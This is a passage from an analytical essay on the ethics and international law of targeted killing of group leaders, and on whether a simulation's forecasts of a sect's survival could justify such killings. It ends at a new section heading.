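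Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become less willing to act alone, which they call the principle of conformity. Such people can share their evidence, defer to a group decision they disagree with, or demand a higher estimate before acting, by asking what the action would be worth if everyone else had judged it harmful. The paper calculates this threshold for a simple case, in which actions are neither good nor bad on average and their true values vary as much as the errors do. With a standard deviation of 20 lives, each government should act only on an estimate above about +11 if there are two governments, or above about +20 if there are four. An estimate of +16 would therefore justify the killing if two governments could act, but not if four could.

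An important assumption here is that the governments' errors are independent. If they all used the same simulation, they would tend to make the same mistake, and each additional government would add less to the danger. But their agreement would also be weak evidence that they were right, since they would all be relying on the same estimate.

*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, objects that people who defied everyone around them, such as Oskar Schindler and Harriet Tubman, have often done great good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the principle might not have improved history overall. Schindler and Tubman rescued people, but Georg Elser, a carpenter working alone, tried to kill Adolf Hitler. The bomb he planted in Munich in November 1939 missed Hitler by 13 minutes and killed eight other people. Few would now say that Elser should have deferred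 to his neighbours.

In a comment on the post, a reader discussing other cases answers that the model assumes everyone is trying to serve the common good. Many Germans who left Hitler alone supported him or were afraid, so their inaction was poor evidence that killing him would do harm. The curse is a better guide for allied governments that have the same goal and have looked at similar evidence. Another reader said he wished that every assassination of an important person he could think of had not happened.

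### When a model could tip the decision

None of these reasons lets a consequentialist ignore good evidence because it came from a computer. Suppose a model forecasts what happens after leaders die and has done well on past cases not used to build it. Four allied governments could each kill a certain leader, and have agreed not to act on an estimate of expected good below +20. One government's estimate is +16, so it holds back. The model then raises the estimated chance of success from 0.30 to 0.40, and the expected good rises to +26. If no alternative scores higher, and the wider costs of retaliation and precedent are already counted, the model's evidence has shifted the decision towards killing.

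A model's estimate would rarely determine whether a killing is justified. A sniper watching a militia leader prepare a massacre doesn't need a model, and where the figures are nearly even, the safety margin rules out the killing even if a model shifts them slightly. The model matters only when it changes the estimate a lot and the other evidence doesn't settle the question. An official should be suspicious of a simulation that does this, especially when he already wanted the answer it gave.

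A government needs less evidence to call off a killing than to order one, because an official who waits can often still act later. If the same model raised the chance of backfire from 0.20 to 0.40, its estimate would fall from +26 to +18, and the government should hold back. But waiting also carries risks, since people may die in the meantime or the leader may disappear. The 2011 model estimated neither risk, so it could not justify a change in either direction.

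## The case for killing only as a last resort

An official who goes only by expected good must kill a leader whenever killing scores best, even if discrediting him would save nearly as many lives. Most people would first ask whether the man has done anything that makes him a fair target, and whether the milder measure would be enough. The last-resort view permits killing only if he is a fair target and the milder measure would not be enough. Someone who holds this view would let the sniper shoot the militia leader, but does not think that a higher expected good is enough to justify killing anyone.

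### Four conditions

The conditions come mainly from the ethics of self-defence. Seth Lazar (2012), in *Necessity in Self-Defense and War*, writes that philosophers generally agree on four. The defender must face an unjustified threat, and there must be some reason to put his interests ahead of the attacker's. His force must be proportionate to the threat and necessary to avert it. The usual reason for putting the defender first is that the attacker is liable, so one can treat the first two conditions together as liability. A further condition, last resort, comes from just war theory, where it governs the decision to go to war.

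A man who builds bombs for attacks on a crowded market is liable if doing so has lost him his right not to be harmed to stop the attacks. Killing him is necessary only if nothing less harmful would stop them without unacceptable risks or burdens, so it is unnecessary if the police can safely arrest him on his way home. It is proportionate only if it prevents enough harm to justify the harm it does, including harm to other people. Blowing up his apartment block with forty neighbours inside could be disproportionate even if there were no other way to reach him. Last resort requires officials to rule out arrest and other reasonable alternatives before they consider killing him.

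### What makes a person liable

Much of the current thinking about liability comes from the American philosopher Jeff McMahan, who distinguishes it from desert in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing* (2005). If someone deserves to die, there is a reason to kill him even when nobody needs protection. If he is merely liable, there is a reason only when his death would serve a purpose, such as averting a threat he is responsible for. When American forces killed Osama bin Laden in 2011, President Barack Obama announced that justice had been done. In *Targeted Killing* (2012), McMahan replies that such killings are justifiable only as defence, if at all, because retribution is not important enough to justify the risk of killing the wrong man or the people near him.

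Philosophers disagree about what makes a person liable to be killed. Judith Jarvis Thomson holds that a person is liable if he will violate somebody's rights unless he is killed, even if he is blameless. Others require him to be culpable. McMahan holds that he must be morally responsible for a threat of unjust harm, through action that lacks objective justification. Under this criterion, a careful driver whose car goes out of control and heads for a pedestrian is liable, because he chose an activity that he knew carried a small risk to others. A man who is about to make a call on a telephone that a villain has secretly wired to a bomb is not liable, because he could not have foreseen the danger. Some critics find McMahan's criterion too strict, since people may need to defend themselves against child soldiers who are not responsible for what they do.

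Targeted killing is especially hard to justify because the target is not attacking anyone when he dies. McMahan answers that a person who plans and prepares a murder has already raised the risk to his victim. If the only chance to stop him comes before the attack, sparing him would unjustly leave the victim in danger. McMahan compares him to a soldier asleep between battles in an unjust war. Past crimes do not make a person liable to defensive killing, though they are evidence of what he is likely to do next.

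They also affect how badly a mistake wrongs the person killed. McMahan imagines two men whom officials wrongly believe to be preparing attacks. One is a former terrorist, while the other never had anything to do with terrorism. Neither is a threat, so neither is liable to defensive killing, but the former terrorist suffers the lesser wrong because his own record made the mistake reasonable. A preacher with no history of violence, chosen because he resembled the successful leaders in a simulation, would have done nothing to invite the mistake.

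McMahan accepts that killing someone who is not liable to be killed can occasionally be the lesser evil. The killing must then prevent substantially more harm to other innocent people than it causes, and more still if it is intentional. This view is close to threshold deontology, and an untested forecast can't justify a killing any better under this view than under that one.

### Putting names on a list

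The Israeli philosopher Daniel Statman (2004), in *Targeted Killing*, defended the practice during the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000. Most people accept that soldiers in a conventional war may kill any enemy soldier, including a conscript who personally threatens nobody. Members of a terrorist organisation have usually joined by choice and bear more responsibility than such a conscript for the danger they pose. Statman concludes that anyone who accepts the killing of soldiers in conventional war cannot object on principle to the targeted killing of terrorists. He thinks a state may treat its campaign as a war when the threat is grave and ordinary policing cannot deal with it. The main alternative he considers is invading the towns where the terrorists live, which kills many more people, most of whom had little or no part in the attacks.

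That is a good argument from necessity when invasion really is the alternative. But Statman also says that every member of such an organisation is a legitimate target, whatever his role, just as every soldier is. McMahan (2011) rejects this for soldiers and terrorists alike in *Who is Morally Liable to be Killed in War*, because liability depends on what a person does. A terrorist who kills people merely for being Israeli Jews relies on the same idea, liability by association. McMahan still thinks most soldiers on an unjust side are liable, because they go armed into a war zone prepared to kill.

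Michael Gross (2006), in *Assassination and Targeted Killing*, worries more about the naming of targets. In an ordinary war, soldiers recognise enemies by their uniforms, so they need no list of names, and they kill without accusing anyone of a crime. Naming particular men implies that they are guilty of something, and a government that thinks a man guilty should arrest and try him. If it kills him for his crimes instead, it is executing him without a trial. Gross recounts that Israel at first treated its targets as dangerous criminals, whom soldiers would try to arrest and could shoot if their own lives were at risk. When this no longer matched what was happening, officials appealed to self-defence.

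Gross sees only one possible justification for killing by name. Fighters who wear no uniform may be impossible to disable in any other way, so an army may need names to identify them. An army that relies on this justification must stop calling its targets guilty and accept that its enemies may list its own soldiers in the same way. Gross still urges caution, partly because killing by name could become an accepted convention of war. If a name takes the place of a uniform, his argument also requires evidence that the man is a fighter, which a charisma score does not provide.

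### Comparing options that may fail

When two methods are equally sure to work, necessity requires the less harmful one. If a woman can stop a man who is trying to kill her either by shooting him dead or by breaking his leg, she must break his leg. Lazar shows that this simple rule fails in more realistic cases.

Lazar first requires the defender to consider harm to bystanders as well as to the attacker, and to give bystanders' injuries more weight because they have no part in the threat. He calls the result "morally weighted harm". He also judges the defender by the evidence available to a reasonable person. If a button under the desk would raise a barrier, but she has no way of knowing about it and so shoots the attacker, the killing was still necessary in the sense that matters for justification. Without this evidence standard, hardly any killing would be necessary, since there is nearly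 always some exact shot that would disable an attacker without killing him.

The choice is harder when the milder method is less likely to work, as is often the case. Disarming an attacker might break his rib and succeed 50 per cent of the time, while shooting him would succeed 90 per cent of the time. If the defender must always use the less harmful method, she would have to disarm him even if that had only a 10 per cent chance of success. A rule that lets her use the most effective proportionate method would allow her to kill him even if disarming him worked 85 per cent of the time, which values his life at less than a five-point improvement in her odds.

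Lazar therefore compares the options in pairs. For each less harmful alternative, he asks whether the extra harm inflicted is justified by the extra harm averted. If one option inflicts 10 units of weighted harm to avert 10, and another inflicts 15 to avert 14, the second inflicts five more units to avert only four more, so it is unnecessary. In general, a harmful option A satisfies the condition if, for every less harmful option B:

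extra harm inflicted by A ≤ extra harm averted by A

Proportionality instead requires comparing a harmful option with inflicting no harm. A killing can be proportionate but unnecessary if an arrest would have been better. Wildman's claim that killing may be preferable to doing nothing addresses only proportionality.

An official deciding whether to kill a distant leader will usually find the necessity requirement harder to meet than someone fighting off an attacker. The person under attack can see who is threatening her and knows that stopping him will end the threat, while the official relies on other people's reports. He may be wrong about whether there is a threat or who is responsible for it, and one man's death may not end it. On Lazar's analysis, such doubts make the harm the official would inflict count for more and the harm he hopes to prevent count for less. In an extreme case they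 rule out force altogether. Lazar concludes that soldiers at war need a more permissive standard, since otherwise they could hardly ever fight justly. A government cannot claim that wartime standard for killing a preacher in peacetime.

### The trouble with "last"

Taken literally, the last-resort condition would forbid every killing except an immediate response to an attack. The American political philosopher Michael Walzer pointed out that nobody can know he has reached the last option, because "there is always something else to do." Diplomats could hold another meeting, and the police could watch a suspect for another month. In *Just War Theory and the Last of Last Resort*, Aloyo (2015) takes up Walzer's point, examines several ways to repair the condition, and rejects them all.

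If war must be the only possible way to achieve a just aim, any peaceful option with the slightest chance of success rules it out. A more sensible version of last resort requires trying only those peaceful options that have a reasonable chance, and giving each a reasonable time to work. Aloyo objects that peaceful options can kill too. If economic sanctions and a war were equally likely to succeed but the sanctions would kill twice as many innocent people, this version would still require trying the sanctions first. He cites a study by Susan Allen and David Lektzian, which found that major sanctions reduced healthy life expectancy more than twice as much as major military conflicts did.

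Delay can also lead to more deaths. Aloyo imagines that, shortly after the Rwandan genocide began in 1994, negotiations had a reasonable chance of ending it but would take two weeks. An armed intervention would have killed half as many people as the genocide over those two weeks, and most of them would have been perpetrators, so waiting for the negotiations to fail before intervening would be indefensible.

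The remaining version compares harms as well as chances of success, so officials need not try a peaceful option first if it would do more harm. *Last Resort and Proportionality*, a chapter on the ethics of war, reads the condition this way, requiring that military action be the least evil means of resistance. Aloyo thinks this version gives the right answers but adds nothing to proportionality, which the philosopher Thomas Hurka has defined broadly enough to require the acceptable option that does the least harm. Aloyo would therefore drop last resort and choose whichever policy is likely to severely harm the fewest innocent people, provided it meets the other conditions of a just war.

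Walzer keeps the last-resort condition because war brings horrors nobody can foresee. Aloyo replies that officials should already allow for this when they estimate a war's harms and its chance of success, and that peaceful policies also have unforeseen effects. This would be a good answer if officials' errors were as likely to favour restraint as killing, but an official who badly wants a leader dead will probably overrate the benefits without noticing, and telling him to estimate accurately will not correct that. Requiring him to take the alternatives seriously may help. If he tries an arrest and it fails, he has learned something and can usually still reconsider, but he cannot undo a mistaken killing.

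It may also be worth keeping the comparison between options separate from proportionality, whatever that comparison is called. Hurka's broad definition combines two judgements, and officials can easily consider whether killing the leader is better than letting the attacks continue but forget to consider whether it is better than arresting him. Aloyo's examples also involve measures applied to whole countries. Discrediting the leader of a small sect would not cause a famine, so the peaceful option should much more rarely kill more innocent people than killing him would.

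John Lango, one of the philosophers whom Aloyo criticises, offers a workable standard for war. Those who support a war must prove with clear and convincing evidence that each properly planned alternative would fail, would be disproportionate or would be substantially more awful. Applied to a killing, this standard puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes to kill, but doesn't require anyone to try hopeless alternatives first.

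The choice of reading can change the decision. Suppose again that killing a leader would save twenty people and capturing him would save fifteen. On Lazar's comparison, five extra lives could well justify killing a man who is fully liable. Someone who reads "last" more strictly would capture him, because a capture that saves fifteen people has not failed. The comparative reading therefore brings the last-resort position close to the consequentialist one when the leader is clearly liable, though the two still differ greatly when he has done nothing to make himself liable.

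### Why influence is not liability

Wildman's criterion can pick out people of that kind, such as the beloved abbot of a strict monastery. Thomson's account requires that a target be about to violate someone's rights, and the abbot threatens nobody. He is also neither culpable nor responsible for any unjust threat. Philosophers disagree about the basis of liability, but none of their answers makes him a target.

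The survival of his monastery is not a wrong either. If killing him would only make the monastery close sooner, it would prevent no unjust harm, so it could not be proportionate or necessary.

Wildman's restriction to groups that advocate extremist violence would protect the monastery, but it describes the group, and a leader's liability depends on what he himself has done. Two examples from McMahan help show when a leader is liable. A woman whose son becomes a murderer is not liable to be killed to stop him, although he would not exist without her. An official who invents bad legal arguments that make torture possible is liable to proportionate defensive harm, even though someone else carries it out. An abbot whose former pupil turns violent on his own is closer to the mother, while a preacher who persuades his followers that God wants them to bomb a market is closer to the official and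 may be liable.

But his incitement is what would make him liable, and the three traits in the criterion don't show whether a leader has incited anyone. A dull, hypocritical leader who orders the bombing is at least as liable as a charismatic one, yet officials who followed the criterion would leave his group alone because it probably won't last. They could also kill a harmless leader because he has the three traits.

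Influence can still matter once officials have independent evidence of wrongdoing. McMahan argues that whether a person is liable to be killed depends partly on how much he contributes to an expected wrongful harm and how far harming him would reduce it. On this view, someone who has culpably supported an unjust war is not liable to be killed if killing him would be ineffective. A leader who directs attacks may therefore be liable when a follower with the same intentions is not. An accurate measure of influence could help officials distinguish between them. *Targeted Killing and the Criminal Law* also raises the question of whether officials can justify selecting one person from a larger group of possible targets, and such a measure could bear on that too. But officials must first establish that everyone in the group is responsible for a wrongful threat, which an influence score cannot do.

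### Why a high rank does not make killing a last resort

A ministry might give its software only the names of leaders whose guilt it has established by other means, and the software might rank killing first among the available actions against each one. That ranking wouldn't prove that nothing else would work, though officials may be tempted to read it that way.

The software compares only the options that somebody listed. If an analyst enters a missile strike, a ground assault and doing nothing, the missile strike may rank well above the others, even though nobody considered arresting the leader, offering him an amnesty or warning the people he plans to attack. Lazar's defender could not have known about the hidden button, so we do not blame her for failing to press it. An official who never asked whether the police could arrest the leader does not have that excuse, because a reasonable person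 in his position would have asked.

Even a complete list of options would show only which one scores best. In the earlier calculation, killing the leader scored +26 and discrediting him scored +23, so a tool that counts every life equally would rank the killing first. But discrediting him would still save 23 lives, so that alternative has not failed, and killing him is not a last resort by Lango's standard.

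The killing may not satisfy Lazar's comparison either. It prevents 32 deaths on balance, nine more than discrediting the leader, but directly kills him and five bystanders. If the official gives each bystander's death double weight, the five count as ten, which is more than the nine additional deaths prevented. The killing is then unnecessary even if the leader's death has no weight. A programmer could add such weights to the tool, but someone must first decide who is liable and how much an innocent person's death should count.

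A well-tested model could help with the narrower question of how likely each non-lethal measure is to fail against a group like this one, and how many people would probably die before officials knew it had failed. The answers would be better evidence about last resort than a ranking, because officials could see whether the alternatives were hopeless or merely ranked below killing.

### Where the three positions part

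How far the three positions differ in practice depends on four factual questions. One is what the 2011 model shows about real groups. Someone who holds the absolute view does not need to answer this, because he would not kill on the model's advice even if the model were accurate. A consequentialist does, because an accurate model could change his estimate of the consequences. On the last-resort view, an accurate model would help to show whether a killing would be effective, but other evidence would have to settle whether the leader is liable to be killed.

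Another question is whether killing leaders reduces violence. If it usually fails or makes matters worse, most such killings do more harm than good by a consequentialist's count and cannot be necessary, so all three positions forbid them. The positions disagree most when killing is likely to work and the leader is plainly guilty.

The last-resort position also depends heavily on whether the people who review a machine's recommendation can really refuse it, because someone has to judge each leader's conduct and each alternative. If reviewers tend to approve the first option they are given, killings will go ahead before anyone has properly checked the conditions. A consequentialist would count the resulting mistakes against the position and might come to prefer a general ban.

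On the absolute view, an analytic tool should never include lethal options. A last-resort theorist might allow them after people outside the system have established liability and ruled out the alternatives. But if users can easily remove that limit, or get round it by giving a lethal option a harmless name, he has reason to agree with the absolutist that the tool should exclude lethal options, even though he would still let the sniper fire.

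## What the law allows against a named person

Officials who believe that killing a leader would be morally right may still have no legal power to order it. Whether international law allows a state to kill a named person depends on where he is, whether there is an armed conflict and what he does in it. For example, a preacher might live by his own strict rules and have several thousand devoted followers, some of whom have bombed markets. A ministry's model might forecast that his sect will last for decades under him but would break up within two years of his death.

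### In peacetime

If the preacher lives in the ministry's own capital and the country is at peace, human-rights law applies. Article 6 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most states have joined, forbids them to take anyone's life "arbitrarily". The UN Human Rights Committee, the expert body that monitors the treaty, explained the word in its *General comment No. 36* (2019), which does not bind states by itself but carries weight with courts. Under its reading, a state may kill someone intentionally only if this is strictly necessary to protect life from an imminent threat. Police may not shoot even an escaping convict unless he seriously and imminently endangers others. A killing can be arbitrary under the treaty even if national law permits it.

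The committee's test is close to the last-resort position, but stricter about timing. McMahan would sometimes permit killing a man who is still preparing a murder, if there will be no later chance to stop him. Under the committee's test, the police could shoot the preacher if he were about to set off a bomb and they had no other way to stop him, but not in order to end his sect.

The best-known case on planned operations is the European Court of Human Rights' *McCann and others v. the United Kingdom* (1995), which applied a similar rule from Europe's human-rights treaty. The British and Gibraltar authorities expected the Irish Republican Army to bomb a military ceremony in Gibraltar on 8 March 1988. They planned to arrest the bombers with help from the Special Air Service, an army special-forces unit. Officers told the soldiers to expect a car bomb that any of the three suspects might set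 off by pressing a button. On 6 March the suspects entered Gibraltar and parked a car. Soldiers in civilian clothes approached them in the street, saw hand movements that looked like attempts to detonate a bomb, and shot all three dead. The suspects carried no weapons or detonator, and there was no bomb in the car, though their explosives turned up later in Spain.

The court accepted that the soldiers had honestly believed they had to shoot, and that what they had been told gave them good reason to believe it. It blamed the people who had planned the operation. Officials had the three suspects' names and photographs, and an arrest team near the border, but let the suspects in. They barely considered that the three might be on a reconnaissance trip, although the ceremony was two days away. A bomb-disposal adviser had looked at the car from outside, noticed that its aerial was out of place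 and reported a suspect bomb, but the soldiers heard that the car definitely held a bomb. Officials had passed on "a series of working hypotheses" as certainties to soldiers trained to keep firing until a suspect was dead.

The court found a violation of the right to life by ten votes to nine (Tan, 1995, *Killing of IRA suspects breached right to life*). In *Case of McCann and Others v the United Kingdom*, the nine dissenting judges, Ryssdal, Bernhardt and colleagues, agreed with the majority about the soldiers but rejected its criticism of the planning, which they thought relied too much on hindsight.

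A ministry that relied on a model could easily repeat the mistake made in Gibraltar. Suppose the model gives a 60 per cent chance that the preacher will order an attack within five years, but an analyst tells the police that the preacher is about to order one. If an officer then shoots the preacher as he reaches into his coat, the officer may have a defence, but the state probably does not.

### When the preacher's group is at war

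If the sect has an organised armed wing that has been fighting the army for months, that is probably an armed conflict, so international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought, also applies. The Human Rights Committee says that a killing consistent with this law is generally not arbitrary. Soldiers may attack enemy fighters at any time, even when they are asleep or retreating, unless they have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. An attacker doesn't have to prove that killing a particular fighter is a last resort, but must take precautions to spare civilians and must not attack if the expected harm to them is excessive relative to the military advantage.

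Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. Whether soldiers may attack the preacher therefore depends on whether he is a fighter or a civilian and, if he is a civilian, on what he is doing. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, tried to settle such questions in *Interpretive Guidance on the Notion of Direct Participation in Hostilities*, written by its legal adviser Nils Melzer (2009). The guidance sets three tests for direct participation. The act must be likely to harm the enemy's military operations or to cause death, injury or destruction. It must cause that harm in a single step, or be an essential part of a coordinated operation that causes it. It must also be meant to help one side against the other. A member of an armed group whose regular job is to do such things has a "continuous combat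 function", and soldiers may attack him until he gives it up.

A preacher who regularly chooses targets and orders bombings has such a function. Under the guidance, a preacher who only praises the war and attracts recruits remains a civilian, even if the sect could not keep fighting without him, because his sermons harm nobody until other people decide to act on them. The same applies to recruiters, financiers and propagandists unless they also take part in the fighting.

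More than 40 experts had discussed the project at five meetings, but some wanted their names removed from the result, and the ICRC published it without naming any outside expert. Michael Schmitt, a scholar of military law who withdrew his name, praised much of the document but disputed several of its rules. Critics particularly objected that it usually treats people who make improvised bombs in a workshop as civilians taking only an indirect part in hostilities. They also objected that a civilian who fights occasionally regains his protection each time he goes home, while a soldier can be attacked even when asleep.

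### Whether soldiers must try to capture him

The sharpest dispute was over a different part of the guidance, which says that even against a lawful target, soldiers should use no more force than they need for their military purpose. Melzer's example is an unarmed civilian who sits in a restaurant and uses a mobile phone to send targeting information to the air force. If the restaurant is in territory firmly held by the other side, its soldiers may be able to arrest him without extra risk, which would make killing him unnecessary. Melzer denies that this amounts to a general duty to capture, and he expects the limit to have little effect in ordinary combat.

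W. Hays Parks, a former US Marine and Pentagon lawyer who had taken part in the project, replied in 2010 that the ICRC had no mandate to write such a rule and had got the law wrong. Armies had never accepted that a soldier must consider capturing an enemy before firing at him, and Parks thought the rule brought police standards onto the battlefield. The legal scholar Ryan Goodman later argued that the drafters of the modern treaties did understand the law to forbid killing an enemy who is plainly defenceless and easy to capture. Schmitt disagreed. The two sides disagree less than they seem to about a firefight, where nobody expects an arrest, but they differ about a man whom soldiers have tracked for weeks in a town they control. A leader whom officials have selected by name is often in that position.

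In *Public Committee against Torture in Israel v. Government of Israel* (2006), known by its case number HCJ 769/02, the Israeli Supreme Court rejected a petition against the government's policy of targeted killings. The court would not rule that such killings are always lawful or always unlawful, so each one has to be judged on its facts. Aharon Barak, who wrote the main opinion, treated members of terrorist organisations as civilians who lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under his broad reading of direct participation, someone who makes a terrorist organisation his home does not regain protection by resting between attacks, and people who plan attacks or send others to carry them out also count as participants.

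Barak then required the army to have strong and convincing evidence of who the target is and what he has done, and placed the burden of proof on the army. It must not kill him if it can arrest and try him instead, though it need not attempt an arrest that would put its soldiers or nearby civilians in too much danger. The expected harm to bystanders must be proportionate. Barak gave the example of a sniper firing from his porch. Soldiers may shoot him even if they might hit a neighbour, but they may not bomb the building and kill dozens of residents and passers-by. After any attack, the army's conduct must be investigated thoroughly and independently, and innocent people harmed should be compensated in suitable cases.

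The condition about arrest comes from Israeli law on proportionality, so other countries can deny that it binds them. Barak also thought arrest was especially practical in territory the army occupies. But his judgment shows that a court can require killing to be something like a last resort, even in wartime and for an army that carries out these killings regularly. The judgment would protect the preacher who only preaches, since Barak did not count distributing propaganda as direct participation in hostilities.

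### Across a border

If the preacher moves to a neighbouring country, the ministry also needs a legal basis for using force there. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against one another except in self-defence against an armed attack or when the Security Council authorises it. The neighbour can also consent. The United States and some other governments claim a right to strike without consent if the country is "unwilling or unable" to deal with an armed group on its territory, but many states have not accepted this.

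Agnès Callamard, then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, explained in 2020 that a targeted killing must comply with the UN Charter, with human-rights law and, if there is an armed conflict, with humanitarian law. Complying with one does not excuse violating another. She applied this test to the killing of Qassem Soleimani, the Iranian general who died with nine other people in an American drone strike near Baghdad airport on 3 January 2020.

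Callamard first asked whether there was an armed conflict. Some lawyers argued that Iran and the United States were already in one because of earlier attacks by Iranian-backed militias, which would have made Soleimani a lawful target. The "first shot" theory holds that the strike itself could have started a conflict and made the laws of war apply. She objected that the war zone would then have consisted of his car and the road beneath it, and that the same reasoning would make every soldier in the world a possible target in peacetime. Neither government had said the two countries were at war. She therefore applied human-rights law, under which she found no evidence of an imminent threat to life and no sign that officials had considered alternatives. Nobody had assessed whether the other nine people were threats.

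The American government also had to justify the strike under the Charter. In its letter to the Security Council, it described an escalating series of attacks and said the strike was meant to deter more. Callamard found that the attacks were separate incidents that had ended. Two of them, a threat to a ship and the shooting down of a drone, had happened months earlier, and others had not been aimed at the United States. The government did not claim in the letter that another attack was imminent, and the attorney general had called imminence a "red herring". The Charter does not allow force in retaliation for an attack that is over. Callamard judged Iran's missile strikes on American bases in Iraq unlawful for the same reason. Iraq had not consented to the American strike on its territory, which also killed a senior commander in its own forces.

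Secretary of State Mike Pompeo called Callamard's conclusions "spurious" and insisted that the United States had acted in self-defence, according to The Iran Primer's *UN: Soleimani Killing "Unlawful"*. Callamard conceded that secret intelligence might have shown a coming attack that only killing him could stop. But she thought the government should then have given the Security Council the evidence, in a form that protected its sources, because outsiders could not otherwise tell whether the killing was defensive.

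Much of this argument depends on the word "imminent". Lawyers usually begin with the *Caroline*, a ship that British forces destroyed in American waters in 1837 because it was supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, demanded proof of a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Governments fighting terrorist groups have argued for a looser test because a bombing can be prepared without visible warning signs such as troops massing on a border. Daniel Bethlehem, a former British government lawyer, proposed in 2012 that officials should also consider how likely an attack is, how much harm it would do and whether they will have another chance to stop it. In a paper leaked in 2013, the US Justice Department went further, arguing that the government need not have clear evidence of a specific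 attack in the immediate future.

Even that paper was about senior operational leaders who were continually planning attacks, and it would not cover a man whose group might become dangerous. Callamard uses the narrower meaning of "imminent", which excludes a threat that "might materialize at some time in the future". UN News' *All drone strikes 'in self-defence' should go before Security Council* reported her warning that states might begin to kill senior officers outside any known war and justify it by necessity instead of imminence.

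### Heads of state

Suppose the preacher wins an election and becomes president. A 1973 treaty on crimes against internationally protected persons requires states to punish the murder of a head of state, head of government or foreign minister, but only when the victim is abroad. Serving heads of state are also immune from arrest and trial in foreign courts. In peacetime, the ordinary rules protect a president at home too, because another state that kills him violates his right to life and uses force against his country.

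A president's office gives him less protection in an armed conflict. Many military lawyers regard a president who commands the armed forces and directs operations as a lawful target, like a general. A ceremonial president with no military role is a civilian. A state that had no right to start the war still broke the UN Charter by attacking, even if the president it targeted was a lawful target once the fighting had begun.

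### What American law means by assassination

President Ford's 1976 ban applied to "political assassination". President Carter dropped the word "political", and President Reagan repeated the ban in 1981 in Executive Order 12333, which says that nobody employed by or acting for the US government "shall engage in, or conspire to engage in, assassination". The order does not define assassination. Congress never enacted the outright ban the Church Committee wanted, so a president can change the rule without Congress.

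Government lawyers have defined assassination narrowly. In a 1989 memorandum for the army, Parks wrote that in peacetime it means murder for political purposes, while in war it means killing an enemy by treachery, for example by pretending to surrender. Killing a lawful military target without treachery is therefore not assassination, even if the attackers choose him by name. Parks cited Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the Japanese commander whose aircraft American fighters shot down in 1943 after codebreakers learned his route. Parks also excluded peacetime killings in legitimate self-defence. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended drone strikes on the same basis in 2010.

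This makes the ban somewhat circular, because an official must decide whether a killing is lawful under other rules before he can tell whether the order forbids it. The ban still has some effect inside the government, since anyone proposing to kill a foreign leader must get lawyers to explain why the killing would not be an assassination.

Presidents have adopted policies stricter than their lawyers thought the law required. Under Barack Obama's 2013 guidance for strikes away from active battlefields, the target had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, capture had to be infeasible, and officials had to be nearly certain that no civilian would die. Donald Trump loosened these rules in 2017, and Joe Biden tightened them again in 2022. CBS News reported in February 2025 that Trump had relaxed Biden's limits, giving commanders more freedom to approve strikes and widening the range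 of people they could target. The administration did not publish the new rules at the time. Although the executive order is public, outsiders in 2026 therefore have a much harder time knowing when American policy requires an attempt at capture.

The administration also changed which body of law it said applied. From September 2025 American forces attacked boats that they said were carrying drugs, killing people on board, and the government told Congress that it was in an armed conflict with drug cartels. That would allow it to treat the crews as enemy fighters instead of criminal suspects. Volker Türk, the UN human-rights chief, rejected this and said the strikes violated human-rights law. A ministry could make the same claim about the preacher by declaring itself at war with his sect, but an armed conflict exists only if there is enough organised fighting, whatever a government calls it.

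### Killings of leaders since 2024

Governments have seldom given clear legal opinions on these killings. In her United Nations report, Callamard cited research showing that between 1945 and 2018 the Security Council formally responded to only about a tenth of the self-defence claims researchers had identified. She argued that silence does not mean consent, partly because the UN does not routinely tell its members when it receives such a claim.

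In July 2024 an explosion in Tehran killed Ismail Haniyeh, the political leader of the Palestinian group Hamas, who was there for a presidential inauguration. Iran called the killing a violation of its sovereignty, and China condemned it as an assassination. Israel admitted responsibility that December. Two months after Haniyeh's death, Israeli aircraft bombed a district of Beirut and killed Hassan Nasrallah, who led the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah. Punishment is not a legal ground for an air strike, though Biden called this one "a measure of justice". The better legal argument was that Nasrallah commanded a force at war with Israel, but that does not settle whether the deaths of others in the buildings were proportionate. Haniyeh's case was harder because he was a political leader and lawyers could disagree about his part in the fighting.

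Israel's attack on Iran in June 2025 killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists, and a group of UN human-rights experts called it an act of aggression. In September Israel bombed a meeting of Hamas leaders in Qatar, which was mediating between Israel and Hamas. The strike missed the most senior leaders and killed a Qatari security officer, among others. All 15 members of the Security Council, including the United States, agreed to a statement that condemned the strike without naming Israel.

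In January 2026 American forces captured President Maduro of Venezuela and took him to New York for trial. Dozens of people died in the raid, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres called it a dangerous precedent. A state that sends troops to seize a foreign president, even without killing him, still has to justify using force against his country. On 28 February the United States and Israel began an air campaign against Iran, and a strike that day killed its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Trump spoke of removing imminent threats. Guterres condemned both the attack and Iran's retaliation. Khamenei was commander-in-chief of Iran's armed forces, so the attackers could argue that he was a lawful target once there was a war, but that would not establish that they were entitled to start it.

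### What a forecast can prove

The model's output does not give the ministry a legal reason to kill the preacher in any of these settings. In peacetime, the ministry may kill him only if he is an imminent threat to somebody's life. In war, it may do so only if he is a fighter or is taking a direct part in the hostilities. His charisma, his consistency and the strictness of his sect are not evidence of either condition. The forecast that the sect will last for decades concerns his future influence and doesn't identify an attack, a victim or a date. A more accurate model would not help, because it would still be forecasting his influence and not whether he meets either condition.

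The killing could also be unlawful because he was chosen by these traits. The Human Rights Committee says that any killing based on discrimination is automatically arbitrary, and it lists religion and political opinion among the forbidden grounds. A government that selected targets partly by how strictly they practised their faith could be accused of such discrimination. It would also have trouble keeping its method secret, since the committee expects states at war to disclose, in general, their criteria for lethal attacks and whether they considered less harmful alternatives.

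The ministry may still use the forecast for other purposes. The committee says states must take reasonable measures against foreseeable threats to life from armed groups, and its treaty requires them to prohibit incitement to religious violence. If the forecast is that the sect will endure, the police have a reason to guard markets, investigate who is buying explosives and find out what the preacher tells his followers in private. A recording of him ordering a bombing would be grounds for arresting him. In an armed conflict, it could also show that he is a lawful target.

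## What the simulation showed and what it could not show

A ministry that guards a market because a preacher's sect will probably endure also relies on the forecast, but a mistake wastes only some police time. How much the forecast should be trusted depends on what happened in Wildman and Sosis's simulation and on whether real groups behave the same way.

### How the program worked

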